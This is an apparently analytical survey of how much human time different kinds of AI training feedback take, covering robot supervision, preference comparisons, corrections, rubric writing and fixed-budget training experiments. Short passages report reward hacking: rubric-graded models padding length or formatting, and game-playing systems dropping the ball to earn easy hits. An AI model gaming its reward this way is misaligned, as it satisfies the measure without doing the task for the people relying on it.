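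Suppose 100 robots complete 700 tasks in 10,000 steps, and ten people spend a combined 20,000 steps helping them. The score is $0.1 \times 700/201 = 0.35$. With another way of assigning people, the robots complete 600 tasks with 10,000 steps of help, for a score of $0.1 \times 600/101 = 0.59$. The second way completes more tasks per step of help. But if the ten people are on shift throughout, the company pays for 100,000 person-steps in both cases, and the first way completes 100 more tasks for the same wages.

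ROHE leaves out the time supervisors spend on call and the demonstrations that trained the first policy. It assumes that all supervisors are equally good, that moving to another robot takes no time, and that every reset takes the same time. Because of the factor $M/N$, the score would double if 20 people instead of 10 shared the same 20,000 steps of help and the robots still completed 700 tasks, even though the company would have hired ten more people for no extra output. The metric is safest for comparing methods with the same staff, robots and task.

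In simulation, the team's own method achieved up to 8.8 times higher ROHE than the alternatives. It prioritises robots that are stuck, then those that are uncertain, then those at risk of getting stuck. The simulations also show that policies trained with equal human effort can need very different amounts of reset time afterwards. For a simulated walking robot, the team compared a policy that had learned from interventions with one that had learned only from demonstrations. The demonstration-only policy was given extra data to match the human time requested by the team's method. Over 10,000 steps after training, a fleet using the demonstration-only policy needed about 11,900 resets and completed no tasks. At five steps each, the resets took 60 per cent of the ten supervisors' time. With the policy that had learned from interventions, the fleet needed 289 resets, which took 1.4 per cent of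 their time, and completed 771 tasks.

### Comparing clips of simulated robots and games

People can judge some movements that they couldn't easily demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. For each comparison, contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds to respond. For standard simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to train policies. At that speed, they would take 35 to 58 minutes. The experiments with human feedback, including those on Atari games, each took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

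These times were low because the clips were short. In some earlier work, people had compared whole runs. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that work but used less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. *Preference Transformer* (2023) later reported that the same simulated robot learned double backflips from 300 human comparisons. That is a third as many comparisons for a harder movement, but the hours saved depend on how long each comparison took.

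*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) measured both comparisons and demonstrations in human time, which few papers did then. It counted 750 comparisons as an hour's work, or 4.8 seconds each, and timed demonstrations by the length of the recorded play. The largest set of comparisons, 6,800, therefore represents about nine hours. Demonstrations took from 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert.

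In Q\*bert, demonstrations and about 1,130 comparisons trained a better player than 6,800 comparisons alone. That is a sixfold saving in comparisons but only a threefold saving in human time, because 1.4 hours of demonstrations and 1.5 hours of comparisons replaced 9.1 hours of comparisons. Across the games, Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance.

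The number of comparisons needed to replace a demonstration varied greatly between games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, no number of comparisons that the team tried produced progress without demonstrations. In Enduro, a racing game, demonstrations made the result worse because the trained system could play better than the demonstrator. The accounting favours demonstrations because it includes an expert game tester's recorded play but not the practice behind it.

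Most of these "human hours" are hypothetical, because a program that knew the game's score usually made the comparisons. When contractors made them instead, performance was similar in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Contractors made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons. They can also teach a different goal from the program's, even if both supply 6,800 labels. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the system sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the restart.

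### Corrections or further demonstrations

*SteerUMI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to compare three kinds of teaching in both episodes and minutes. The first is ordinary demonstration with handheld grippers, which people use directly on the objects without a robot. The second adds a headset that shows the motion the current policy would make, and the system keeps the part of a demonstration that follows a strong disagreement between person and policy. The third is HG-DAgger correction on a real robot. For stacking cubes, each method supplied 100 training episodes per round. The score measures progress through the task, and 1 means completion.

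| Teaching method | Training episodes | Collection time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger on the robot | 100 | 150 minutes | 0.84 |
| HG-DAgger on the robot | 300 | 450 minutes | 0.88 |
| Guided handheld demonstrations | 200 | 200 minutes | 0.74 |
| Guided handheld demonstrations | 300 | 300 minutes | 0.85 |
| Guided handheld demonstrations | 400 | 400 minutes | 0.94 |
| Ordinary handheld demonstrations | 400 | 200 minutes, if each takes 30 seconds | 0.79 |

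At 300 episodes, HG-DAgger leads the guided method by three points. Xu and colleagues emphasise that the guided method overtakes it when both have a little over 400 minutes. But at 200 minutes, HG-DAgger leads by at least ten points, assuming its score doesn't fall after the first round. HG-DAgger is therefore the better choice for a team with one afternoon, and the guided method is better for a team with a full day.

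Measuring effort in minutes instead of episodes also changes the comparison with ordinary demonstrations. At 400 episodes each, the guided method leads by 15 points, but this does not show that it makes better use of people's time. Only about half of the guided attempts contained a disagreement and counted towards the quota, so 400 episodes took about 800 attempts. If an ordinary demonstration takes the same 30 seconds as a guided attempt, 400 of them take 200 minutes. In that time, the guided method had reached 0.74, five points below the ordinary demonstrations. This difference is small and comes from one task, and nobody tested whether 800 ordinary demonstrations would have matched the guided method's 0.94.

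These times depend on who puts the cubes back and when. The 90 seconds for each HG-DAgger episode include starting the run and resetting the robot and the scene. The 30 seconds for a handheld attempt may not include a reset. If they don't, and a reset takes 15 seconds (an invented figure), a guided round would take 150 minutes, the same as an HG-DAgger round.

In *TILDE* (2026), an automated teacher monitors the robot, decides when to intervene and makes the correction. On a task of folding a dishcloth, 60 episodes with automated corrections gave a score of 65.3, matching 30 episodes of HG-DAgger, in which a human makes the corrections. The automated system collected episodes roughly twice as fast, so the two methods took about the same collection time. Automated correction probably takes much less human time, since nobody has to watch continuously. People may still have to reset the cloth,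 which would then account for most of the human time.

Hours of recorded data track human effort more closely than episode counts do, but they allow two forms of feedback to be compared only if both are reported in hours. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) reports that success at folding clothes rose from 34 per cent with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84 per cent with 120 hours. Starting from a different model trained on ten sub-tasks, three rounds of corrections raised success from 58 to 93 per cent. Both forms of feedback helped, but readers can't tell which helped more per hour because the corrections are reported in rounds. Recorded hours also leave out the time spent on resets. The project's 32,518 robot demonstrations last 532 hours, or 59 seconds each, and a 30-second reset after each one (again an invented figure)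 would add another 271 hours.

Taking over a robot hand requires more preparation than taking over a car. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) taught a robot with two 20-jointed hands to handle a marker pen. When the robot was about to fail, the operator chose a moment from the previous five seconds and the system moved the robot back to it. The operator then matched their own hand to the robot's pose before taking control, which the system transferred over two seconds. Without this alignment, the start of each correction would have taught the robot to adjust its fingers rather than to recover from the mistake. The alignment takes human time but adds no useful training data, so counting frames of correction would omit that time. Counting episodes, as Zhu and colleagues did to compare corrections with additional demonstrations,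 also omits it. They could not use corrections for rotating the marker in the hand, because moving the robot back did not return the marker to its earlier position.

Two sets of corrections with the same number of episodes can teach a robot different things. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compares corrections in which operators took over after an error with those in which they took over before it. The researchers examined ten successful runs of each policy across 12 combinations of task and number of demonstrations. Policies trained on late corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, or almost two per run, compared with 21 for policies trained on early ones. The late corrections had apparently taught the robots to make recovery movements even when no error had occurred. Early takeovers may require closer monitoring, though, because the operator has to anticipate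 the error.

The guidance in SteerUMI had a similar effect. Without the headset display, people gave the same number of corrections but chose their own ways of doing the task. Success at stacking cubes then fell from 40 to 15 per cent after training, whereas with the display it rose to 55 per cent. Human effort can therefore make a policy worse when corrections conflict with what it already does.

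A developer must also choose how much of each corrected run to train on. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) compares training on complete runs, including the robot's own actions, with training on the human segments alone. Complete runs contain more frames for the same human effort, so a comparison at equal frames would understate the effort needed to train on human segments alone.

### Ratings from people and costs assumed for programs

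Few user studies compare forms of robot feedback on both time and mental load. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) does so with people with paralysis who might use an assistive robot. Participants watched videos of a robot and expressed their preferences through a questionnaire, pairwise comparisons and their own words. The researchers varied the order of the methods.

Participants took about two minutes longer to comment in their own words than to complete the questionnaire, but they rated commenting as less mentally and physically demanding. Commenting may therefore be better for someone who tires quickly or finds it hard to operate a screen, even though it takes longer. The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words, so the average time is a poor guide to how long any one user will take. The protocol ended sessions at 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, so the recorded time would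 understate the burden of any session that reached the limit.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares corrections with full demonstrations in a simulator for defending an area with drones. Of 30 people who agreed to take part, 11 gave demonstrations and completed the NASA-TLX. They rated correcting a policy as less demanding than controlling the drones themselves on every scale except physical demand. The difference in mental demand was large. If every demonstration rating is paired with every correction rating, the demonstration was more demanding in about 113 of the 121 pairs. However, correcting can feel easier per minute and still require more minutes of watching. The sample is small, and most participants had no experience controlling drones, which probably made full control harder for them than for trained operators.

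Many robot-learning experiments use a program as the teacher, because a person could not supervise a hundred robots through every variation of a method. In the simulated tests of LazyDAgger and Fleet-DAgger, the supervisors were policies that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning. The papers counted the supervisors' actions and assumed how long a switch or a reset would take. A programmed teacher reacts instantly, does not tire and always gives the same answer in the same situation.

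In Fleet-DAgger's physical test, two members of the research team supervised four robot arms that pushed a cube, and the method that had led clearly in simulation led only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest this happened partly because a person may choose any of several equally good pushes, which makes the policy uncertain and leads it to request help it does not need. The simulated supervisor always chose the same push, so this problem did not arise in simulation.

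Assumptions about how long people take to give feedback are especially important when a simulation compares different types of feedback. For example, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* defines its feedback types without durations, so a program can supply a demonstration as quickly as a rating. An experiment with such a simulated teacher can estimate how many ratings substitute for one demonstration, but not how much time a person would need for each.

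## Production records for rubrics

A comparison takes new human time for every pair of outputs, but most of the work on a rubric happens before there are outputs to grade. When a model does the grading, the human time spent on the rubric is fixed, so the time per graded output falls as the project uses the rubric more.

### From a task to a tested rubric

For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for the notes that an AI system drafts from recordings of medical appointments, and kept a record of the work. For each case, a clinician read the patient's history and a transcript, typically of about 400 words, then compared three to five AI-written notes and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote criteria, either from scratch or by editing a pre-filled draft, and gave each a whole-number weight for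 its clinical importance. Finally, a language model scored the best and worst notes three times each. The rubric passed only if every score for the best note was higher than every score for the worst.

The clinicians reported 919 hours over five months, an average of 17.7 minutes for each of the roughly 3,100 rubrics that passed. A typical rubric had five criteria. The average is 9.5 minutes across all 5,797 rubrics they created and 33.5 minutes across the 1,646 used in the finished benchmark. All three averages are accurate, so a paper that reports one has to state which rubrics it counted.

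Other projects add reviewers. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a model produced a first draft, an expert wrote and weighted the criteria, and at least one other expert sent faulty ones back until no problems remained. Senior experts then spot-checked about 30 per cent of the tasks. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), experts tested each rubric by using it to grade their own reference answer. For *PRBench* (2025), a set of finance and law rubrics, an independent expert judged every criterion at the end of the project and agreed with 93.9 per cent.

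Reviewing rubrics takes time even when the reviewers change nothing. In *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts examined 32,274 criteria and recommended 3,842 edits, removals, mergers and splits, about one for every eight criteria. Their records cover 1,051 candidate tasks, and the final benchmark kept 406 of these, so much of their work went into rubrics that aren't in the benchmark.

### Hours per criterion

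*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports. People wrote all its prompts and criteria from scratch. One expert wrote each prompt and its criteria, a second gave feedback until both experts were satisfied, and a third did an independent final review. The project took over 2,800 hours and produced 101 prompts with 2,593 criteria, which is about 28 hours per prompt, or 65 minutes per criterion.

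Both averages are best read as upper bounds on the time for writing rubrics, because the hours also cover writing the prompts and may cover other work, such as grading. Nine experts graded 303 AI-written reports to check the model judges. At 250 words a minute, reading all of the reports once would take about 105 hours. If all nine experts read every report, the total would be nearly 950 hours.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch Bench II*, made rubrics for the same kind of system with far less labour. Experts spent over 400 hours reviewing the 9,430 criteria for its 132 tasks. According to the project's README, a model extracted the criteria from published expert articles and rejected those that the article did not support. Annotators then reworded the criteria and removed duplicates, and domain experts reviewed them last. The 400 hours come to about 2.5 minutes per criterion,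 or three hours per task. They may not include the annotators' revisions, and they leave out the weeks or months that experts spent writing the articles.

*DeepResearch Bench II* has 3.6 times as many criteria as *ResearchRubrics* but took a seventh of the reported hours, so ranking the two projects' effort by number of criteria would put them in the wrong order. Descriptions of the criteria can also mislead. Mercor's leaderboard for *DeepResearch Bench II* calls its criteria "expert-written", although a model drafted them. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) is more informative because it lists *ResearchRubrics* as manual and *DeepResearch Bench II* as semi-automatic.

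| Project | Who drafted the criteria | Reported hours | Time per rubric | Time per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Experts | 2,800 | 28 hours | 65 minutes |
| Li and colleagues | A model, from expert articles | 400 | 3 hours | 2.5 minutes |
| Shah, Hines and colleagues | Clinicians, sometimes from a draft | 919 | 18 minutes | About 3.5 minutes |

Automation explains only part of the difference. Each criterion took about 18 times as long in *ResearchRubrics* as it took the clinicians, even though people had the final say over the wording in both projects. A clinician has just read the short transcript that the criteria refer to, while someone who writes criteria for a research report may first have to find out what a correct report would contain. The hours in the table are also not weighted by skill.

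Criteria can differ so much in form that an average per criterion means little. *PPT-Eval* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 120 PowerPoint tasks. Its criteria are small programs that inspect the edited slides, arranged in a tree so that an agent can earn partial credit. Two models drafted the trees. Six experts then revised them in two rounds and simulated half-finished tasks to check whether the scores made sense. This took about 150 hours, or 75 minutes per task.

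Readers can infer little about the hours a project took from its size alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, an OpenAI test. This would have taken about 2,060 hours, or eight per physician, at the pace of expert review in *DeepResearch Bench II*, but 52,000 hours, or 200 per physician, at the pace of *ResearchRubrics*.

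Payments are no easier to convert into hours. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts worked on each question in turn, and each earned $44 to $74 per question. The total was about $154,000 for 872 questions, or $177 per question, including a reference answer. That would pay for about 3.5 hours of work at $50 an hour but only 1.2 hours at $150 (both rates are hypothetical).

### When a rubric takes less time than comparisons

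Suppose a rubric takes $H$ hours to produce, and a model then grades outputs with it unaided. The alternative is for people to compare the outputs in pairs, at $m$ minutes per pair. $N$ outputs make $N/2$ pairs, so the rubric takes less human time once

$$N > \frac{120H}{m}.$$

The table gives the break-even number of outputs for one prompt, rounded up to whole pairs. The times per rubric come from the clinicians, *PPT-Eval*, *DeepResearch Bench II* and *ResearchRubrics*.

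| Time to produce the rubric | 2 minutes per comparison | 10 minutes per comparison | 60 minutes per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| 75 minutes | 76 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 hours | 180 | 36 | 6 |
| 28 hours | 1,680 | 336 | 56 |

Some of these combinations are unrealistic, because outputs that need long rubrics also take long to compare. The reports in *ResearchRubrics* average about 5,200 words, so just reading two of them takes 42 minutes. At that speed, a rubric that takes 28 hours to produce saves time only if it is used to grade more than 80 reports. *ResearchRubrics* graded only three per prompt, which a person could have read in about an hour. If the only purpose had been to rank those three systems, reading the reports would have been much faster than producing rubrics.

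Published rubrics remain useful after the first paper, though. Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) uses both *ResearchRubrics* and *DeepResearch Bench II* to compare its own system with three commercial ones. The experts did no further work for this comparison, so the hours they had already spent now cover more outputs.

Rubrics reach the break-even point sooner when a project tests many versions of one system. Shah, Hines and colleagues graded 70 notes per case, ten from each of seven versions of their system. Each rubric took 17.7 minutes, or about 15 seconds of clinician time per note. Comparing notes by hand would have been quicker only if a clinician could compare two notes in less than about half a minute. The machine grading that replaces human grading is also cheap. The judge model in *Autorubric* (2026) cost about $12 for 50 training steps on about 320 prompts.

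The calculation favors rubrics too much in one respect, because it assumes that people would compare every pair of outputs themselves. A reward model trained on human comparisons can also score any number of outputs, including answers to new prompts, while a rubric written for one prompt is usually no use for another. For training, it is therefore fairer to compare a set of rubrics with a set of human comparisons that took equally long to produce. At the clinicians' pace, rubrics for 3,500 prompts would take about 1,030 hours. In that time, people could make 6,200 comparisons at ten minutes each, or 31,000 at two minutes, though these counts don't show which set would train the better model.

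Rubrics also need upkeep. A model that earns rewards for meeting criteria may learn to meet them without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) names longer answers and heavier formatting as common forms of it. Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports tended to score higher, though some of the extra length was probably useful content. Suppose people spend $U$ hours revising the rubric after every $V$ graded outputs. The break-even point becomes

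$$N > \frac{120H}{m - 120U/V}.$$

A rubric that takes three hours to write breaks even with two-minute pairwise comparisons at 180 outputs if it needs no upkeep. If it needs a half-hour revision after every 100 outputs, it breaks even at 257. If it needs that revision after every 30 outputs, it never breaks even, because half an hour spread over 15 pairs is two minutes per pair, which is as long as the comparisons take.

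A rubric can become less useful as models improve, even if nobody exploits it. When Shah, Hines and colleagues moved to newer underlying models, the median score rose from about 84 to 95 per cent, and at least a quarter of the notes got full marks. Criteria that most notes satisfy no longer help to choose between them, so someone has to write harder ones. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead has a model compare pairs of responses during training and add criteria for the differences it finds.

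### Rubrics that models write

Training uses far more prompts than most benchmarks contain. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. Writing a rubric for each would have taken some 12,000 hours at the clinicians' pace, so they had language models write the rubrics from each prompt and a reference answer. During training, the model being trained generated 16 responses to each prompt, and a judge model scored them against the rubric to produce the rewards. At that rate, even a rubric for long reports that took 28 hours to write would make up for that time after five passes through the data.

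Much of the human contribution moved to the reference answers, although stronger models wrote some of those too. Reference answers vary in how much guidance they give. One science question asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, affect solubility. The one-sentence reference answer states that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The model turned this into seven criteria, including one with a weight of 4 for explaining how immulcifiers work. An expert who checked the rubric would probably have corrected the word.

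In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model derive criteria from the contrast between a preferred and a rejected response, and discarded rubrics that failed to reproduce the preference. Where people supplied the preferences, their effort went into comparing responses.

Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, used people only to check the model judges. Models wrote 14,450 criteria for financial reports, and three experienced analysts judged a sample of 4,052 items to test whether the verdicts of a three-model panel matched theirs. The panel's verdicts alone then determined which criteria were kept. Almost three quarters were rejected because the three models did not agree on every report, and another 1,087 because every report got the same verdict, nearly always that it met the criterion. This left 2,600 criteria, less than a fifth of those written, but the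 human effort is the same whichever number is reported.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) produces rubrics without human preferences or rubric annotation. The system has a model draft several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates sample responses, adds missing criteria and removes shallow ones. Its scores matched those from expert-written rubrics 9 per cent better than the best rival method's did. The researchers still needed expert-written rubrics to evaluate the automatic ones.

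### Human-written against model-written rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues compared the two by training the same small model with different rubrics on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, then testing each version on 1,000 others.

| Source of the training rubrics | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 34.8% |
| A model that saw reference answers | 35.9% |
| The same model without reference answers | 32.0% |

The model's rubrics matched the physicians' only when it had the reference answers. The physicians' rubrics might have had an advantage, since the test used criteria that physicians had written. However, the model that wrote the rubrics was o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. In a related run with slightly more training prompts, rubrics that the larger GPT-4o wrote without reference answers gave a score of 34.2 per cent. Using 3,500 physician-written rubrics, instead of rubrics a model wrote from the prompts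 alone, may therefore have raised the score by anywhere from half a point to almost three points. Both models are now old, and a current one might match the physicians without reference answers.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation* found a larger advantage for human-written rubrics. Training with them gave better results than training with o3-mini's rubrics on seven of nine scores. The differences ranged from 0.4 points in favour of o3-mini's rubrics to 9.4 points in favour of the human-written ones.

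Rubrics also affect how well a model judges finished outputs. In *RubricBench* (2026), DeepSeek-v3.2 judged correctly 38.8 per cent of the time without a rubric and 57.8 per cent with one it wrote itself. Human-written rubrics improved on self-written ones by about 26 per cent across all the judges, including Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest models. This suggests that the judges had trouble choosing criteria rather than applying them.

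The criteria that models miss tend to be specific ones. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated model-written rubrics 4.1 out of 5 for completeness and expert-written rubrics 4.5. The model sometimes overlooked unusual obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs. *RubricRAG* (2026) likewise found that models captured the general intent of human rubrics but not their fine detail.

Expert material helps most where a model has little knowledge of the profession. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics that a model wrote from the task prompt alone with rubrics that it derived from practitioners' real documents. In 30 conventional financial occupations, the prompt-only rubrics scored 89.2 per cent on the paper's own measure and the document-based rubrics 90.7 per cent. In 27 specialised occupations, the prompt-only rubrics scored 78.0 per cent and the document-based rubrics 99.1 per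 cent. A project with limited expert time could let models write the rubrics for conventional work and save its experts for the rest.

Shah, Hines and colleagues make a stronger case for model-written rubrics, partly on cost. At $100 an hour, a clinician's rubric cost $29.50, while a model's cost about two cents. They used each rubric to rank the same notes and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. For the first four versions of the system, two clinicians' rubrics agreed better with each other (0.47 to 0.57) than a model's did with a clinician's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, the model's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' (0.42 to 0.46) at least as well as the clinicians' did with each other (0.38 to 0.43).

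The paper attributes this partly to better model-written rubrics. But the model apparently wrote only one rubric per case, so the notes had changed but not the rubrics. The notes had become so good that their scores clustered near the top, which made any two rankings likely to differ. The result supports using cheap model-written rubrics for routine checks on a system that already works well. It is weaker evidence that they could have guided the earlier improvement, when the clinicians' rubrics still agreed better.

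Using a model to expand human criteria can also lower agreement between a model judge and human graders. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand the wording of their criteria and add examples, agreement fell from between 0.72 and 0.76 to between 0.51 and 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Short examples in the experts' own criteria, by contrast, had raised agreement by one to three points. A word count would have ranked the model-expanded criteria higher, even though they produced lower agreement.

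### Principles that cover every output

Different prompts can share criteria. Wang, Zhou and colleagues built a shared list of standards for each financial occupation, and a new task could take 60 to 70 per cent of its criteria from that list. They estimate that this cut the time to construct a rubric from about four hours to 35 minutes. The estimate excludes the work of building the lists, which included collecting 1,723 professional documents and has to be spread over all the tasks that use them.

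A few sentences can govern everything a model writes, as the written principles do in Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022). OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) score responses against explicit rules. Chen and colleagues place Constitutional AI among the early attempts to make unspoken standards explicit, and group rule-based rewards with rubrics of yes-or-no criteria.

Suppose ten people each spend 40 hours agreeing on a page of principles, and a model uses the page to revise a million outputs. The 400 hours come to about 1.4 seconds of human work per output. The data file contains only the final page, with no record of the meetings or rejected drafts. The same work would be reported as perhaps 20 items if principles were counted, or a million if revised outputs were counted.

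General wording saves time but leaves things out. Gunjal and colleagues found that a model trained with one fixed list of criteria for every prompt, such as "response is concise", did worse than one trained with rubrics specific to each prompt. In *AdaRubric*, experts rated fixed lists 1.6 out of 5 for completeness. A broad principle may do better than a fixed checklist if the model can work out what the principle requires in each case.

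Model-written rubrics also depend on such general instructions. Gunjal and colleagues told their writer models to use expert guidance, cover several aspects of quality, give important criteria more weight, and make each criterion possible to judge on its own. Those instructions shaped about 40,000 rubrics, so an hour spent improving them could change every rubric in the collection, whereas spending it on a single rubric would change the reward for only one prompt.

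## Training experiments under a fixed budget

Researchers can time people to compare how long each kind of feedback takes, but they need training runs to find a substitution rate. In the usual design, researchers fix a budget, spend it on different mixtures of feedback, train the same starting model on each mixture and compare the results.

The unit of the budget can change which type of feedback performs better, because it determines which runs count as having equal budgets. Suppose a demonstration takes three times as long as a comparison. A team that gives up 5,000 demonstrations can collect 5,000 comparisons if the budget is in items, or 15,000 if it is in hours. Comparisons could therefore perform worse than demonstrations under the item budget and better under the hour budget, even with the same labellers and training code.

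### Re-pricing the book summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* reports both how long labellers took and experiments that trained models on different mixtures of their work. The researchers first trained a six-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on sets of about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations of passage summaries. For the two smaller sets, they then collected about as many comparisons as demonstrations, trained a reward model on the comparisons and ran one round of reinforcement learning.

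| Demonstrations only | Demonstrations + comparisons | Better summaries | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 + 5,000 | About equal | 1,080 hours against 720 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 + 10,000 | The mixed set | 2,170 hours against 1,440 |

The hours are calculated from the project's own timings of 6.5 minutes for a demonstration and about a third of that for a comparison. A tie when effort is measured in items therefore becomes a saving of a third when it is measured in hours. The saving depends on the labelling interface. If labellers had judged one pair per passage instead of three, each comparison would have taken four minutes and the first mixed set would have taken 875 hours, a saving of only a fifth.

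After the model had learned from 5,000 demonstrations, one more comparison helped about as much as one more demonstration. After 10,000 demonstrations, one more comparison helped more. Judging by bits alone, we would have expected the demonstration to help more, since it contains far more bits than a comparison.

The researchers also plotted these runs against hours, but they didn't run an equal-hours test. That would have required training on 5,000 demonstrations and 15,000 comparisons, which together take labellers as long to produce as 10,000 demonstrations. Every run started from at least 5,000 demonstrations, so the experiment can't show how few would have been enough.

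### Four tasks and a thousand training runs

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. They split each budget between demonstrations and preference pairs, with demonstrations making up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the total. In more than 1,000 training runs, they fine-tuned models of one to eight billion parameters for summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics.

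They mainly trained on the preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a chosen output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls as the chosen output gains probability relative to the rejected one.

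Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone gave the best results. As the budget grew, the best mixtures contained a larger share of preferences, often three for every demonstration. On three of the four tasks, training on 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 preferences worked as well as training on 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preferences. The smaller set has fewer of both, so it costs less whatever the price of each. At the book project's speeds, it would take about 270 hours to produce, compared with 1,800 for the larger set.

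Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. They read 50 answers to maths problems and found that the untrained model often gave an answer without any working, even when told to reason step by step. Preference training alone produced some working but not the required format. They suggest that step-by-step answers were so far from the model's usual style that DPO, which penalises large departures from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, limited how far it could shift towards them. Lowering $\beta$ helped slightly, which fits this explanation. Using a tenth of a 10,000-example budget for demonstrations largely solved the problem and improved maths performance by 15 to 20 per cent.

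Nobody labelled data specifically for these runs. For mathematics, GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations and made the preference judgements, and the instruction-following data were also synthetic. The summarisation preferences came from paid labellers, but the demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, which the book-summarisation paper describes as often poor. Preferences may therefore have done better in summarisation partly because the demonstrations were weak, and a project that paid trained writers might find a different balance between the two.

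### Which advice survives a change in prices

Counting examples treats a demonstration and a preference as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore recalculated what their mathematics and instruction-following runs would have cost at other price ratios. They didn't need to train again, because changing the price changes a run's cost but not its score. The table shows the same calculation for two sets of 5,000 examples, one with only demonstrations and the other with a quarter demonstrations and three quarters preferences.

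| Price of a demonstration to price of a preference | Cost of the mixed set relative to demonstrations alone |
|---|---|
| 10:1 | 33% |
| 5:1 | 40% |
| 2:1 | 63% |
| 1:1 | 100% |
| 1:5 | 400% |

The advice to begin with some demonstrations holds at every ratio of demonstration cost to preference cost, because preferences alone train a poor model. The advice to spend most of the remaining budget on preferences holds from 10:1 to 1:1, but not when a demonstration is much cheaper than a preference, as at 1:5. In the text projects that timed both activities, a demonstration took between 1.5 and about 5 times as long as a judgement, which is within the range where both pieces of advice hold.

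The study's estimate for human labour is less reliable than the simulation. It cites a price of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a preference, and concludes that the ratio of the first to the second is between 1:1 and 2:1, but these prices give 0.75:1 to 1.5:1. At 0.75:1, the mixed set in the table would cost 25 per cent more than demonstrations alone, so it would have to produce a better model to be worth buying.

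Neither price was for the work in question. The first comes from *Dynabench* (2021), which reports the cost of obtaining and checking items for three datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. Writing one sentence takes much less work than answering a chatbot prompt. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) calculated the second, $0.67, from a list price, although Raghavendra and colleagues describe it as a sum that another team had paid. Google Cloud charged about $0.11 per 50 words for classification, and an example contained 304 words. The calculation leaves out the cost of training annotators.

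Other sources give very different prices for a preference. In *HRLAIF* (2024), three annotators judged each pair for a total of ¥6.3, or about 30 US cents per judgement at the exchange rate of the time. Lambert puts the price of a human preference in 2026 at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. Dividing one project's price for demonstrations by another's price for preferences therefore mostly measures differences in wages, countries and tasks. The ratio is informative only when both prices come from the same workforce doing the same kind of task.

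### A learner that divides improvement by cost

All the mixtures so far were fixed before training began. The translation system that Kreutzer and Riezler built instead chose between corrections, markings and its own output as training went on. A second network, the regulator, made the choice and learned from a reward of

$$r = \frac{\Delta}{c + \alpha}.$$

$\Delta$ is the change in translation quality on a validation set after the update, $c$ is the human effort the feedback required, and $\alpha$ is a small constant, set to 1, that prevents division by zero. Effort was measured in simulated character edits and clicks, and training on the system's own output counted as zero.

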